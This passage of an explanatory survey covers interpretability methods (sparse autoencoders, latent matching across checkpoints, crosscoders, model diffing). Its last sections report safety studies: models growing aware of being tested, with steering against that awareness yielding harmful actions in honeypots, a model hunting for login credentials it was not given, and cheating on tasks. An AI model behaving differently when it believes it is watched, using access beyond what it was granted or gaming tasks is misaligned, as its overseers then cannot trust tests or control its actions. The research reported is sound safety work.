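The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, makes the SAE use few latents at a time, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every decoder direction, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

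The L1 penalty also pushes the strengths of active latents below the values that would rebuild x best. A top-k SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)), with L = ‖x − x̂‖².

Exactly k latents are then available for every input, however many concepts it contains. In both versions, some latents stop activating during the SAE's training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in this way when they took no countermeasures, and 7% were dead in their largest SAE when they did. Two SAEs with the same total number of latents can therefore have different numbers of working latents.

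SAEs are more sensitive than CKA to rare concepts. If an SAE has no latent for a concept, its average squared error rises by roughly the concept's variance, whereas a concept's contribution to CKA depends on the square of its variance. Still, an SAE with a limited number of latents tends to leave out the rarest concepts.

The sparsity penalty can also produce latents that don't correspond to the network's features. In the two-dimensional example, the activation (3, 1) contains the plural feature at strength 3 and the formal-style feature at strength 1. An SAE can reconstruct it exactly with one latent for each feature, for an L1 penalty of 3 + 1 = 4, or with a single "formal plural" latent pointing along (3, 1), for a lower penalty of √10 ≈ 3.16. If this combination is frequent enough, the SAE may learn a latent for it even though the network represents two separate features.

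### From two dictionaries to births and deaths

An SAE trained on the final checkpoint may not work on earlier ones. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests this on the unembedding weights of Pythia-160M, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into scores for the next token. The SAE reconstructed the final weights well but failed on early checkpoints. Thirty-two SAEs trained separately, one per checkpoint, could reconstruct their own checkpoints but needed many more active latents. Latents with the same number in successive SAEs also had no particular relation to each other.

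Researchers therefore have to match the latents afterwards. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on each checkpoint, with the same size, settings and data.
2. Compute a similarity score for every pair of latents from two neighbouring checkpoints. With 32,768 latents in each SAE, this gives about 1.07 billion scores.
3. Pair the latents one to one so that the sum of the scores is as high as possible. The standard algorithm for this is the Hungarian method.
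4. Accept only the pairs whose score reaches a threshold.
5. Count the remaining latents at the earlier checkpoint as deaths and those at the later checkpoint as births.

The Hungarian method doesn't always pair a latent with its closest counterpart. Suppose the earlier checkpoint has latents a and b and the later one has c and d. The scores are 0.9 for a and c, 0.8 for a and d, 0.85 for b and c, and 0.1 for b and d. Taking the best pair first matches a with c and leaves b with d, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian method pairs a with d and b with c, for a total of 1.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the Hungarian method gives two survivors, while taking the best pair first gives one survivor, one death and one birth.

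The method also pairs latents that have nothing in common, since every latent must have a partner. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that, for SAEs trained on the same network, the cosines of paired latents fall into two groups, one high and one low. The paired latents in the low group usually have unrelated meanings, so a threshold between the groups is easier to justify. Between two checkpoints, the gap may be less clear, because a feature's direction can change by any amount.

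A birth or death in this procedure means only that no match was found. Two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint from different random seeds also leave many latents unmatched, even though the network is identical. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that the share of latents matching between seeds rose as the SAEs trained on more activations. It uses a looser rule, which lets several latents share a partner and counts a match when the cosine exceeds 0.9. Stopping SAE training early will therefore probably produce more births and deaths.

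These errors add up when researchers link matches into lineages. Suppose the network keeps a concept throughout training, and the procedure finds it again 95% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability that its lineage remains unbroken is 74% over six steps, and 0.04% over the 153 steps between all of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. Using more checkpoints makes neighbouring ones more alike, which should make each match easier, but it can still make a stable concept look short-lived.

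### What the similarity scores assume

The cosine between two decoder directions, (d_u·d_v)/(‖d_u‖‖d_v‖), requires only the SAEs' weights. Using it to match latents assumes that the layer's coordinates mean the same thing at both checkpoints. If the layer rotates, the cosine can favour a wrong match. In the example with the 90-degree turn, the old formal-style direction and the new plural-noun direction are both (0, 1), so this wrong pair gets the highest score, a cosine of 1.

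The other common score is the correlation between two latents' activations on the same inputs. If a_u(s) is the strength of latent u on input s and ā_u is its mean, the correlation is

r(u, v) = Σₛ (a_u(s) − ā_u)(a_v(s) − ā_v) / (‖a_u − ā_u‖ ‖a_v − ā_v‖).

A rotation does not affect this score if the SAEs find the same features before and after it. Stecher and colleagues use the score with the Hungarian method and a threshold of 0.5. The score relies on a concept keeping its firing pattern and on the sample containing enough cases to show it. In a sample of 20,000 token positions, a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 is active about twice, so its correlations depend largely on chance. Stecher and colleagues sensibly count a latent as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5% of the sample, or 100 positions, but this excludes many narrow concepts.

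Correlation can also fail to distinguish two concepts that always occur together in the sample. In a top-k SAE, a latent can stop firing because other latents have become stronger and pushed it out of the top k, even if its own input from the encoder is unchanged.

Neither score measures whether two latents have the same effect on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of this, alongside how many have high cosine similarity. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

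Researchers who match latents by cosine similarity also have to choose whether to compare encoder or decoder weights. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* uses the decoder directions, following a proposal by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. One reason to prefer them is that encoder weights depend more on the rest of the dictionary, because the encoder has to distinguish each latent from others with overlapping directions. The research group EleutherAI found that both choices usually give the same pairs, and that the pairs on which they disagree mostly have low cosines. However, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that encoder and decoder matches can agree on many pairs while far fewer of these pairs are closely aligned, so a similarity threshold is still needed.

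*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), which matches latents between layers using only their weights, found that matching became harder when more than about 100 latents were active at once. A study of checkpoints should therefore keep the number of active latents constant, or changes in sparsity may look like changes in the network.

### When one latent becomes several

Cunningham and colleagues found two other latents for apostrophes, one for words like "I'll" and one for words like "don't". An SAE at one checkpoint might have a single latent for all apostrophes, while the SAE at the next has several for different kinds. Most people would say the network still represents apostrophes, but whether the procedure matches the original latent to a later one depends on how many latents replace it.

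The calculation is simple if latents are either on (1) or off (0). Let an old latent A split evenly into k new latents that never fire together. Each part B fires on a fraction q of all tokens, so A fires on a fraction kq. Whenever B is on, A is on too, so their covariance is

q − (kq)(q) = q(1 − kq).

The variance of A is kq(1 − kq), and that of B is q(1 − q). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

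r = √((1 − kq) / (k(1 − q))).

For q = 0.01, the results with a threshold of 0.5 are:

| Number of parts | Correlation with the old latent | What the procedure records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 1 survivor, 1 birth |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1 survivor, 2 births |
| 4 | 0.49 | 1 death, 4 births |

In all three cases, the new latents together fire on exactly the same tokens as the old one. Since r is always below 1/√k when k is at least 2, an even four-way split can never reach 0.5, whatever the value of q. With a threshold above 0.71, even a two-way split counts as a death.

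When a rare latent splits unevenly, the correlation r between the old latent and one of its parts is about the square root of the share of firings that the part keeps. With a threshold of 0.5, a part therefore has to keep roughly a quarter of the old latent's firings to count as a match. The activations of real latents also vary in strength, so r is higher for a part that keeps the strongest activations and lower for one that keeps the weakest.

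The cosine has a similar problem. If the k parts have perpendicular directions and the old latent points along their average, its cosine with each part is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.5 for four. Parts of one concept probably share some of their direction, which would raise the cosines, but one-to-one matching would still accept only one part.

A minimum firing rate can also hide new latents. If a latent that fires on 0.8% of tokens splits in two, each half fires on 0.4%, below the 0.5% that Stecher and colleagues require. If the matching considers only live latents, it records the loss of the original latent but not the appearance of the two new ones.

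When a latent splits between checkpoints, the network may not have changed. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* describes two kinds of latents that a larger SAE might gain: latents for information that the smaller SAE missed, and finer versions of latents that the smaller SAE already had. Changing the SAE's size between checkpoints could therefore produce splits without any further training of the network. Keeping the size fixed removes this cause, but the SAE can still divide its latents differently when other concepts become stronger or weaker.

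A researcher can check for splits by testing whether a few new latents together predict a "dead" one, since in the on/off case the parts' activations add up exactly to the old latent's. Another check could use the containment index, CI(u, v), which is the share of the tokens activating u that also activate v. Stecher and colleagues use it to arrange latents into hierarchies. Between checkpoints, the index from each part to the old latent would be 1, however many parts there are. A latent that fires on nearly every token would also score close to 1, so the check needs a comparison with chance. Stecher and colleagues link latents in their hierarchy only if they fire together more than twice as often as chance would predict.

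### An early test on Pythia-70M

*Sparse Features Through Time*, by Inglis, was one of the first attempts to match latents through training. It was a four-week project for BlueDot's March 2024 AI alignment course. Inglis trained SAEs on several checkpoints of Pythia-70M and concluded that their latents could be matched reliably and that simpler features appeared earlier than complex ones. The second finding fits the distributional simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that networks learn simple statistics of their data first. In the longer term, he wanted to apply the method to larger models and identify potentially deceptive capabilities.

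The project showed that the approach was worth pursuing, but measuring how much of the network persists also requires comparing the match rate between checkpoints with the rate between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint. The order in which features appear in the SAEs may also differ from the order in which the network learns them. An SAE may add a latent for a concept only when the concept has enough variance for the latent to reduce reconstruction error noticeably. If complex concepts are rarer or start out weaker, they could appear later in the SAEs than in the network.

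### Populations of latents in a bilingual model

Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, used SAEs to study the training of a Japanese–English model with 1.8 billion parameters, without matching latents between checkpoints. They trained an SAE on layer 12 at each of six checkpoints: steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active at a time. The training text came from Wikipedia, half in each language.

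For each latent, the researchers collected up to 50 of the texts that activated it most strongly. They called a latent English or Japanese if at least 90% of these texts were in that language, and mixed otherwise. Early in training, most latents were mixed and responded to apparently random fragments. By step 10,000, more latents were English or Japanese, such as one for the English word "known" and another for the Japanese word for "equipment". The share of mixed latents later rose again, but by then they had coherent meanings. One responded to definitions of terms in both languages.

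The team also labelled the first 100 latents at each checkpoint by hand. Latents for single tokens became common first, followed by latents for broader concepts. This matches the order Inglis reported, in a much larger model. However, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels are subjective.

The published version, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025), covers all layers of five models with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters. It replaces the hand labels with an automatic score for how closely related the tokens that activate a latent are. For example, if "dog" accounts for 50% of a latent's activations, "cat" for 40% and "hat" for 10%, the entropy, which measures how spread out the activations are across tokens, is 0.41. Grouping "dog" and "cat" by meaning lowers the entropy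 to 0.14. The score, which the researchers call monosemanticity, is 1 − 0.14/0.41 ≈ 0.66. A latent that responds to only one token scores 1 by definition, so a high average does not necessarily mean that the latents represent broad concepts.

In the middle of the largest model, most latents were mixed and had low scores until about 400 million training tokens. Between 400 million and 4 billion tokens, the share of mixed latents fell sharply and the scores rose. After that, the share rose again while the scores stayed high. At the end of training, one latent responded to both "assign" and its Japanese translation. This second rise was strongest in the middle layers, and weaker in the 150-million-parameter model than in the largest one.

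Inaba and colleagues compare populations of latents and do not follow individual ones. The same rise in the share of bilingual latents could therefore occur because an English latent and a Japanese latent merged, because both disappeared and an unrelated bilingual latent took their place, or because the network kept all its features and the SAE assigned its latents differently.

Matching also has difficulty when two equally frequent latents merge into one. The split calculation applies in reverse, so the bilingual latent has a correlation of about 0.70 with each of its predecessors. A one-to-one procedure with a threshold of 0.5 therefore matches it to one predecessor and records the other as lost. Tiny differences in their scores could determine whether the English or the Japanese latent is matched.

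Comparing populations requires no matching threshold, and a change in the share of bilingual latents is meaningful even if no individual latent has a clear counterpart. But the SAEs can still affect the percentages. A top-k SAE uses 32 latents per token even at step 10, when the network has learned almost nothing, so some of the early random-looking latents may exist only because the SAE had to reconstruct the activations. In the first version of their paper, the researchers warn that too many latents can fragment a concept and too few can merge several. They also suggest that latents in the lower layers respond to unrelated tokens partly because the model's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens is larger than the SAE's dictionary.

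They tested whether the bilingual latents mattered by adding parts of the finished 3.7-billion-parameter model's activations to those of a checkpoint from step 10,000. At layer 14, they encoded the finished model's activation with its SAE, kept only 5,000 latents of one type, decoded them and added a tenth of the result to the checkpoint's activation. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better.

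| Latents added | English text | Japanese text | All text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 | 22.43 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 | 22.28 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 | 22.17 |
| Bilingual | 18.36 | 25.20 | 21.96 |

Bilingual latents helped most in both languages, although the overall improvement was only about 2%. They may have helped partly because they can be active on text in either language and so pass on more of the finished model's activation. With 1,000 latents and twice the strength, they no longer lowered the overall perplexity.

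In this experiment, the earlier model's later layers could use vectors from the finished model, so at least some directions probably kept their role after step 10,000. Because the researchers added thousands of latents at once, the result does not show which directions did.

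## Crosscoders that compare two models, from October 2024

Matching compares two dictionaries that would differ somewhat even if the network had not changed. A crosscoder avoids this step by learning a single dictionary for both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), a note they describe as preliminary. Model diffing means comparing the internals of two models to find what changed, much as programmers compare two versions of a file.

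The researchers first used crosscoders to compare the layers of one model. They write that an alternative is to train a separate SAE for each layer and then group latents with similar activity, but that the randomness of SAE training may make this difficult. A crosscoder groups the latents during training. For two models, it needs about as much computation as two SAEs that each have as many latents as the crosscoder.

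### One strength, two directions

Let x_A and x_B be the activations of models A and B on the same token. Each model has its own encoder weights, and the crosscoder adds up what the two encoders produce:

f = ReLU(W_enc^A x_A + W_enc^B x_B + b_enc).

The result is one list of latent strengths for both models. Each model also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared list:

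x̂_A = W_dec^A f + b_A and x̂_B = W_dec^B f + b_B.

If dᵢ^A and dᵢ^B are the decoder directions of latent i in the two models, training minimises

L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢ^A‖ + ‖dᵢ^B‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty that multiplies each latent's strength by the sum of its two directions' lengths. Because the penalty depends on this product, the lengths can vary, unlike in Cunningham and colleagues' SAEs. Researchers use these lengths to judge how strongly each model represents a concept.

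In the 90-degree rotation example from the beginning, the same input gave the activation (3, 1) at checkpoint A and (−1, 3) at checkpoint B. A latent for plural nouns could have the encoder weights (½, 0) for A and (0, ½) for B, so its strength is ½×3 + ½×3 = 3. Its decoder directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine of 0, but the crosscoder still has one latent for plural nouns, with the same decoder norm at both checkpoints.

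In a crosscoder, a concept thus counts as the same if its firing pattern is the same, even if its direction changes. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model, most latents' directions drifted substantially, even between layers where the decoder norm remained high. The directions were still much more stable across layers than chance would predict.

### Sorting latents by decoder norm

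To find out which model a latent belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write this relative decoder norm as

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d^chat‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^chat‖, ‖d^base‖)).

The base model is the network after pretraining, and the chat model is the same network after fine-tuning for conversation. Δ is 1 for a latent with no base direction, 0 for one with no chat direction, and 0.5 for one whose two directions are equally long. The paper calls a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent may still be present in the base model, because Δ reaches 0.9 when the base direction is a fifth as long as the chat direction.

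The measure also depends on the overall size of the activations. If fine-tuning doubled the length of every activation and changed nothing else, a concept equally important in both models would have Δ = ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75, which is outside the shared range. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in their chat model, which moved the whole distribution of Δ upwards. Rescaling each model's activations to the same average size before training the crosscoder should remove most of this effect. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled activations in this way across the layers of their 18-layer model.

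In their main comparison of two models, the researchers trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups by relative norm. Each model had between four and five thousand latents specific to it, about 1% of the total for both models together, and the rest were shared. Some of the latents specific to the base model represented conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But the researchers chose these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents.

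Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models. This is good evidence that most concepts survived fine-tuning, because the crosscoder's loss does not require the two directions to agree. But for a few thousand shared latents, the correlation between the directions was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way in these cases, but they did not investigate this in depth. The crosscoder may instead have combined two different features, one from each model, because they were active on the same tokens.

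### How the penalty can make a shared concept look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways that the L1 penalty can produce the three clear groups by itself. The groups therefore don't prove that fine-tuning added some concepts and removed others.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has strength 1 whenever it is active. Let c be the concept's true contribution to one model's activation and x the length of the latent's decoder direction in that model. If no other latent is involved, training minimises

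(c − x)² + λx.

The derivative with respect to x is −2(c − x) + λ, which is zero at x = c − λ/2. A length can't be negative, so if c is smaller than λ/2, the best length is 0.

With λ = 0.3, every contribution shrinks by 0.15, down to a minimum of 0. A concept that contributes 1 to the chat model gets a direction of length 0.85. If the same concept contributes 0.1 to the base model, its base direction has length 0. Δ is then 1, and the crosscoder labels the concept chat-only even though the base model also has it.

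The true contributions of 1 and 0.1 would give Δ = 0.95, which is also above the cut-off, so here the penalty turns a weak concept into an absent one without changing the label. The penalty can also change the label. If the base contribution is 0.3, the true Δ is 0.85, which is below the cut-off. Shrinkage reduces the lengths to 0.85 and 0.15, which gives Δ ≈ 0.91, so the concept is labelled chat-only.

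The other problem is latent decoupling, where a chat-only latent represents a concept that other latents represent in the base model. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to both models. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, leaving out λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active on the same tokens also have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and they rebuild the activations equally well. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent. If the crosscoder learns the two separate latents, fine-tuning appears to have deleted one concept and created another, when nothing has changed. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine similarity of 1 in a trained crosscoder.

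Lindsey and colleagues had considered another penalty, which multiplies a latent's strength by √(‖d^A‖² + ‖d^B‖²). In the decoupling example, this penalty would be √2 ≈ 1.41 for the shared latent and still 2 for the pair, so training would favor the shared latent. A short base direction would also no longer shrink to exactly zero, because the penalty would push it toward zero less strongly as it got shorter. They chose the L1 version partly because they wanted to find model-specific latents, and recommended the alternative for uses where these don't matter. This choice probably helped make the three groups look so distinct.

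### Latent scaling and the BatchTopK crosscoder

To test how often these problems occur, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes the chat direction of a supposedly chat-only latent and calculates how much of it the base model's activations contain. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the method finds the number β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖β f(xᵢ) d^chat − h^base(xᵢ)‖²,

where h^base(xᵢ) is the base model's activation on input xᵢ. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

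β^base = Σᵢ f(xᵢ) (d^chat · h^base(xᵢ)) / (‖d^chat‖² Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²).

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β^chat, and the ratio ν = β^base/β^chat measures how strongly the latent is present in the base model relative to the chat model. In the shrinkage example, if both models represent the concept in the same direction and nothing else interferes, ν = 0.1, which is the concept's true relative strength. In the decoupling example, ν = 1. Because of superposition, even a concept that exists only in the chat model can have a ratio slightly above 0.

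Two further ratios show which problem has occurred. If the latent's base direction has shrunk to zero, the missing part is in the base model's reconstruction error, so the researchers repeat the calculation with the errors instead of the activations. If other latents represent the concept, it appears in the base model's reconstruction, so they also repeat the calculation with the reconstructions. They call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They chose these cut-offs, but they also compared the crosscoders over a range of thresholds.

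They trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. One used the L1 penalty. The other used BatchTopK, which has no penalty and so doesn't directly push weak directions to become shorter. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps only the n × k largest values of fᵢ(‖dᵢ^base‖ + ‖dᵢ^chat‖) and sets the rest to zero, so an input with many concepts can use more than k latents and a simpler one can use fewer. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two separate latents take up two of the n × k places and a shared latent takes up only one.

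The team set both crosscoders to use about 100 latents per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, and the team compared these with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative norms.

| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents that are really chat-specific | A minority | Most |
| Error ratios of chat-only latents | Up to about 0.5 | Almost zero |
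| Reconstruction ratios of chat-only latents | Overlap significantly with those of shared latents | No overlap |
| Share of the gap between base and chat model closed by all latents, early tokens | 78% | 78% |
| Effect of the half with higher relative norms, early tokens | About the same as the other half, or smaller | 50%, against 6% for the other half |

The last two rows come from a causal test. The researchers added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting predictions still differed from the chat model's own, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The early tokens are the second through tenth of each response, where the two models differ most.

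This is the strongest evidence for BatchTopK, because it doesn't depend on latent scaling. Both crosscoders contained about the same amount of information about the difference between the models, but the relative norm indicated which latents held it only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. When the team ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the best half did almost as well as the best BatchTopK half on the early tokens, so the L1 crosscoder had also found real differences, which its decoder norms did not separate from the artefacts. The team saw similar artefacts in L1 crosscoders that other researchers had trained, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

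Many of the BatchTopK latents had clear meanings. One was active on requests for harmful instructions, another when the user stated something false, and a third on questions about personal experiences, especially the model's own. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, which mark where the user's and the model's turns begin and end. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at these tokens alone had at least as much effect as adding the best half of the latents. Much of what the crosscoder found therefore concerns the format of a conversation. A base model has less reason to learn this format, so it is plausible that the latents for it are new.

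Even with the better crosscoder, all the latents together closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, and the chat model's reconstruction errors had slightly more effect than its reconstructions. Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of small models, so it is uncertain whether the results hold for larger ones.

They also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Suppose the base model has a feature for dangerous chemicals that is active on chemistry texts, and fine-tuning extends it to users' questions. The crosscoder gives each latent one strength per input, so a single latent can't be active for the chat model and inactive for the base model on the same question. It may instead learn a shared latent for the chemistry texts and a chat-only latent for the questions. Latent scaling would confirm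 that the second latent is chat-specific, because the base model doesn't activate the feature on those questions, yet most people would say that an existing concept had broadened. This problem matters more when researchers train crosscoders on many checkpoints from pretraining, because the inputs that activate a concept have more time to change.

### Reserving latents for each model

The L1 penalty can produce too many model-specific latents, but crosscoders can also miss real differences. A latent for a concept that contributes 1 to each model reduces the total squared error by up to 2, while a latent for a concept in only one model reduces it by up to 1. If there are more concepts than latents, the crosscoder will tend to leave out concepts that only one model has.

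*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses this with a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides the latents in advance into three sets, one for model A, one for model B and one for both. It rebuilds A's activations only from A's latents and the shared ones, and does the same for B. A latent in A's set always has a direction of length 0 in B, and B's reconstruction error does not affect it during training. The method uses BatchTopK to limit the number of active latents.

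The researchers first tested it on artificial data, where they knew the correct answer. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions, of which about 51 existed only in model A and another 51 only in model B. Each data point activated a few concepts, and the activations were sums of their directions. For model B, they also applied a random affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift) to imitate a different architecture. They then trained the crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

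The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, particularly when there were fewer latents than concepts, which the researchers consider the most realistic case. But the dedicated-feature crosscoder usually had more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it had put in one model's set, and others were latents that matched no concept. In both crosscoders, exclusive concepts appeared later in training than shared ones, although the delay was shorter with dedicated latents. Stopping a crosscoder's training too early may therefore make two models look more similar than they are.

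Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that more false positives are acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. This argument is less convincing for tracking concepts through training, because every false positive looks like a concept that has appeared or disappeared. Researchers also can't use the number of exclusive latents to measure how much two checkpoints differ, because they set that number before training the crosscoder. Even two copies of the same checkpoint would each have latents reserved for them.

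They also compared real models from different developers, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. These models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to align corresponding stretches of text. To test whether the shared latents corresponded across models, they took a steering vector that made Llama sycophantic, or excessively agreeable to the user. They found the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to this vector and averaged those latents' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. No single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original vector, so the test did not just reuse one of the crosscoder's own directions.

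Testing whether a latent is truly exclusive to one of these models is harder, because nobody knows the correct answer. The researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to transfer each latent's direction. They then steered both models and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent scores 5 if its effect did not transfer at all. Exclusive latents from the dedicated-feature crosscoder had the top score more often than the most model-specific latents of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. Shared latents scored about the same in both crosscoders.

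A high score can also mean that the map is poor. The researchers trained it to minimise average squared error, which gives little weight to rare or weak concepts, so it might fail to transfer a concept that both models have. The comparison between the two crosscoders is still informative, because both used the same kind of map. It also agrees with a difference in the decoders, where the standard crosscoder's 500 most Llama-specific latents still had Qwen directions typically about an eighth as long as their Llama directions.

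The dedicated latents also revealed differences that matter to users. One in Qwen controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama made the model assert American superiority. In a separate comparison, a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B controlled whether the model refused to reproduce copyrighted text. The standard crosscoder found only one version of the Qwen latent, which was broader and less exclusive to Qwen. Steering shows that these latents affect behaviour, whether or not the other model has a weak version of the same concept.

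### Following evaluation awareness through post-training

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the company used model diffing before releasing the model to find what had changed during post-training, the phase that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic used a single SAE, not a crosscoder. Researchers had already used a related comparison to study "sleeper agents", models with deliberately hidden bad behaviour.

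The team trained the SAE on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint and confirmed that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints. They then ran an early post-training checkpoint and the final model on the same texts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased. Some of these texts were honeypots, invented situations where a model could do something harmful.

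Several of the latents that increased the most on the tests for harmful behaviour were related to fake or fictional content. One, active on false statements and invented terms, ranked first on the honeypots and a research sabotage test, third on a financial crimes test and fifth on a blackmail test. Anthropic interprets this as growing evaluation awareness, meaning that the model increasingly represented these situations as tests. The final model also said more often that it was being tested.

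The team measured activations only on the honeypot prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase. Latents changed little on ordinary pretraining documents, so a general increase in activation is unlikely. However, the honeypots closely resembled situations that Anthropic had used in training, so the increase may partly reflect familiarity with this kind of text.

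Anthropic thinks the model could probably recognise tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition later became more prominent. The result does not mean that a new concept appeared, and the method is poorly suited to finding one because the SAE has only the latents it learned from one checkpoint. The SAE also makes the opposite assumption from a crosscoder, since it reads the same fixed directions at every checkpoint. If a feature turned towards one of these directions during training, the latent's activation would rise even if the model used the concept no more than before. A stable average reconstruction error makes large changes of this kind less likely but can't rule them out for a few rare features.

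Anthropic therefore tested whether the representations affected behaviour. On 100 honeypot prompts, the final model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never took the harmful action. The team then steered it away from directions associated with fiction and testing, including those of the latents that had increased. The model mentioned tests less often, and for some directions it took the harmful action in as many as 8% to 9% of cases. Steering with ten random latents led to no harmful actions, so the effect was not simply due to disturbing the model. In the financial-crimes scenarios, the steered model still took no harmful actions.

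Anthropic repeated the comparison for later models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, it reports that latents for narrative storytelling had become more active on the tests for sabotage, framing someone for a crime and blackmail. Anthropic suggests this may be because the model increasingly treated these situations as stories or role-play. When it separately monitored selected latents on transcripts from reinforcement learning, it found no substantial increase in those for evaluation awareness or deception. These findings are compatible because they concern different texts and latents, but they show how much the conclusion depends on which latents researchers group under "evaluation awareness".

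For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found no particularly concerning pattern of change during post-training, and latents for science-fiction AI became less active on the tests for harmful behaviour. This comparison does not measure how aware of tests the final model was, and a concept that is already strong at the first checkpoint is easy to miss in a list of the largest increases. In the same system card, a separate method that translates activations into words indicated very high rates of unspoken evaluation awareness on the blackmail test. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

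The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more basic difficulty, which is that the causal effects of individual latents often changed between checkpoints and had no clear correlation with changes in activation. Anthropic found this while trying to explain why some unwanted actions, such as cheating on tasks, had become more common during post-training. Even within one model, a latent's effect could depend on its strength. In one case, the model was searching for login credentials that it had not been given. Strengthening a latent for unsafe code made the model refuse to continue, while weakening it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means, so both changes reduced the search. If such a latent becomes more active during training, researchers can't tell from this alone whether the unwanted behaviour will become more or less likely.

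## Carrying one dictionary forward through training, from December 2024

Researchers can also avoid matching latents between checkpoints by reusing a dictionary. They train an SAE on one checkpoint and apply it to another, either unchanged or after training it further. Latent 4,017 keeps its number at the second checkpoint, but it may no longer represent the same concept.

### Frozen dictionaries

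In the simplest version, researchers keep the SAE frozen, give it activations from another model, and check how well it reconstructs them. They often test this by replacing that model's activations with the reconstructions and measuring how much the prediction loss rises.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, ran this test in July 2024. With an SAE from the base version of Mistral-7B, the chat version's loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80. An SAE trained on the chat version gave 1.78, so the base SAE transferred almost perfectly by this measure. But the base SAE explained only 61% of the variance in the chat activations, compared with 69% for the chat SAE. These figures leave out the fewer than 1% of activations that were unusually large, which the base SAE could not reconstruct. Transfer failed completely for Gemma 2B, whose weights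 had changed unusually much in fine-tuning, and the loss rose from 3.13 to 10.12.

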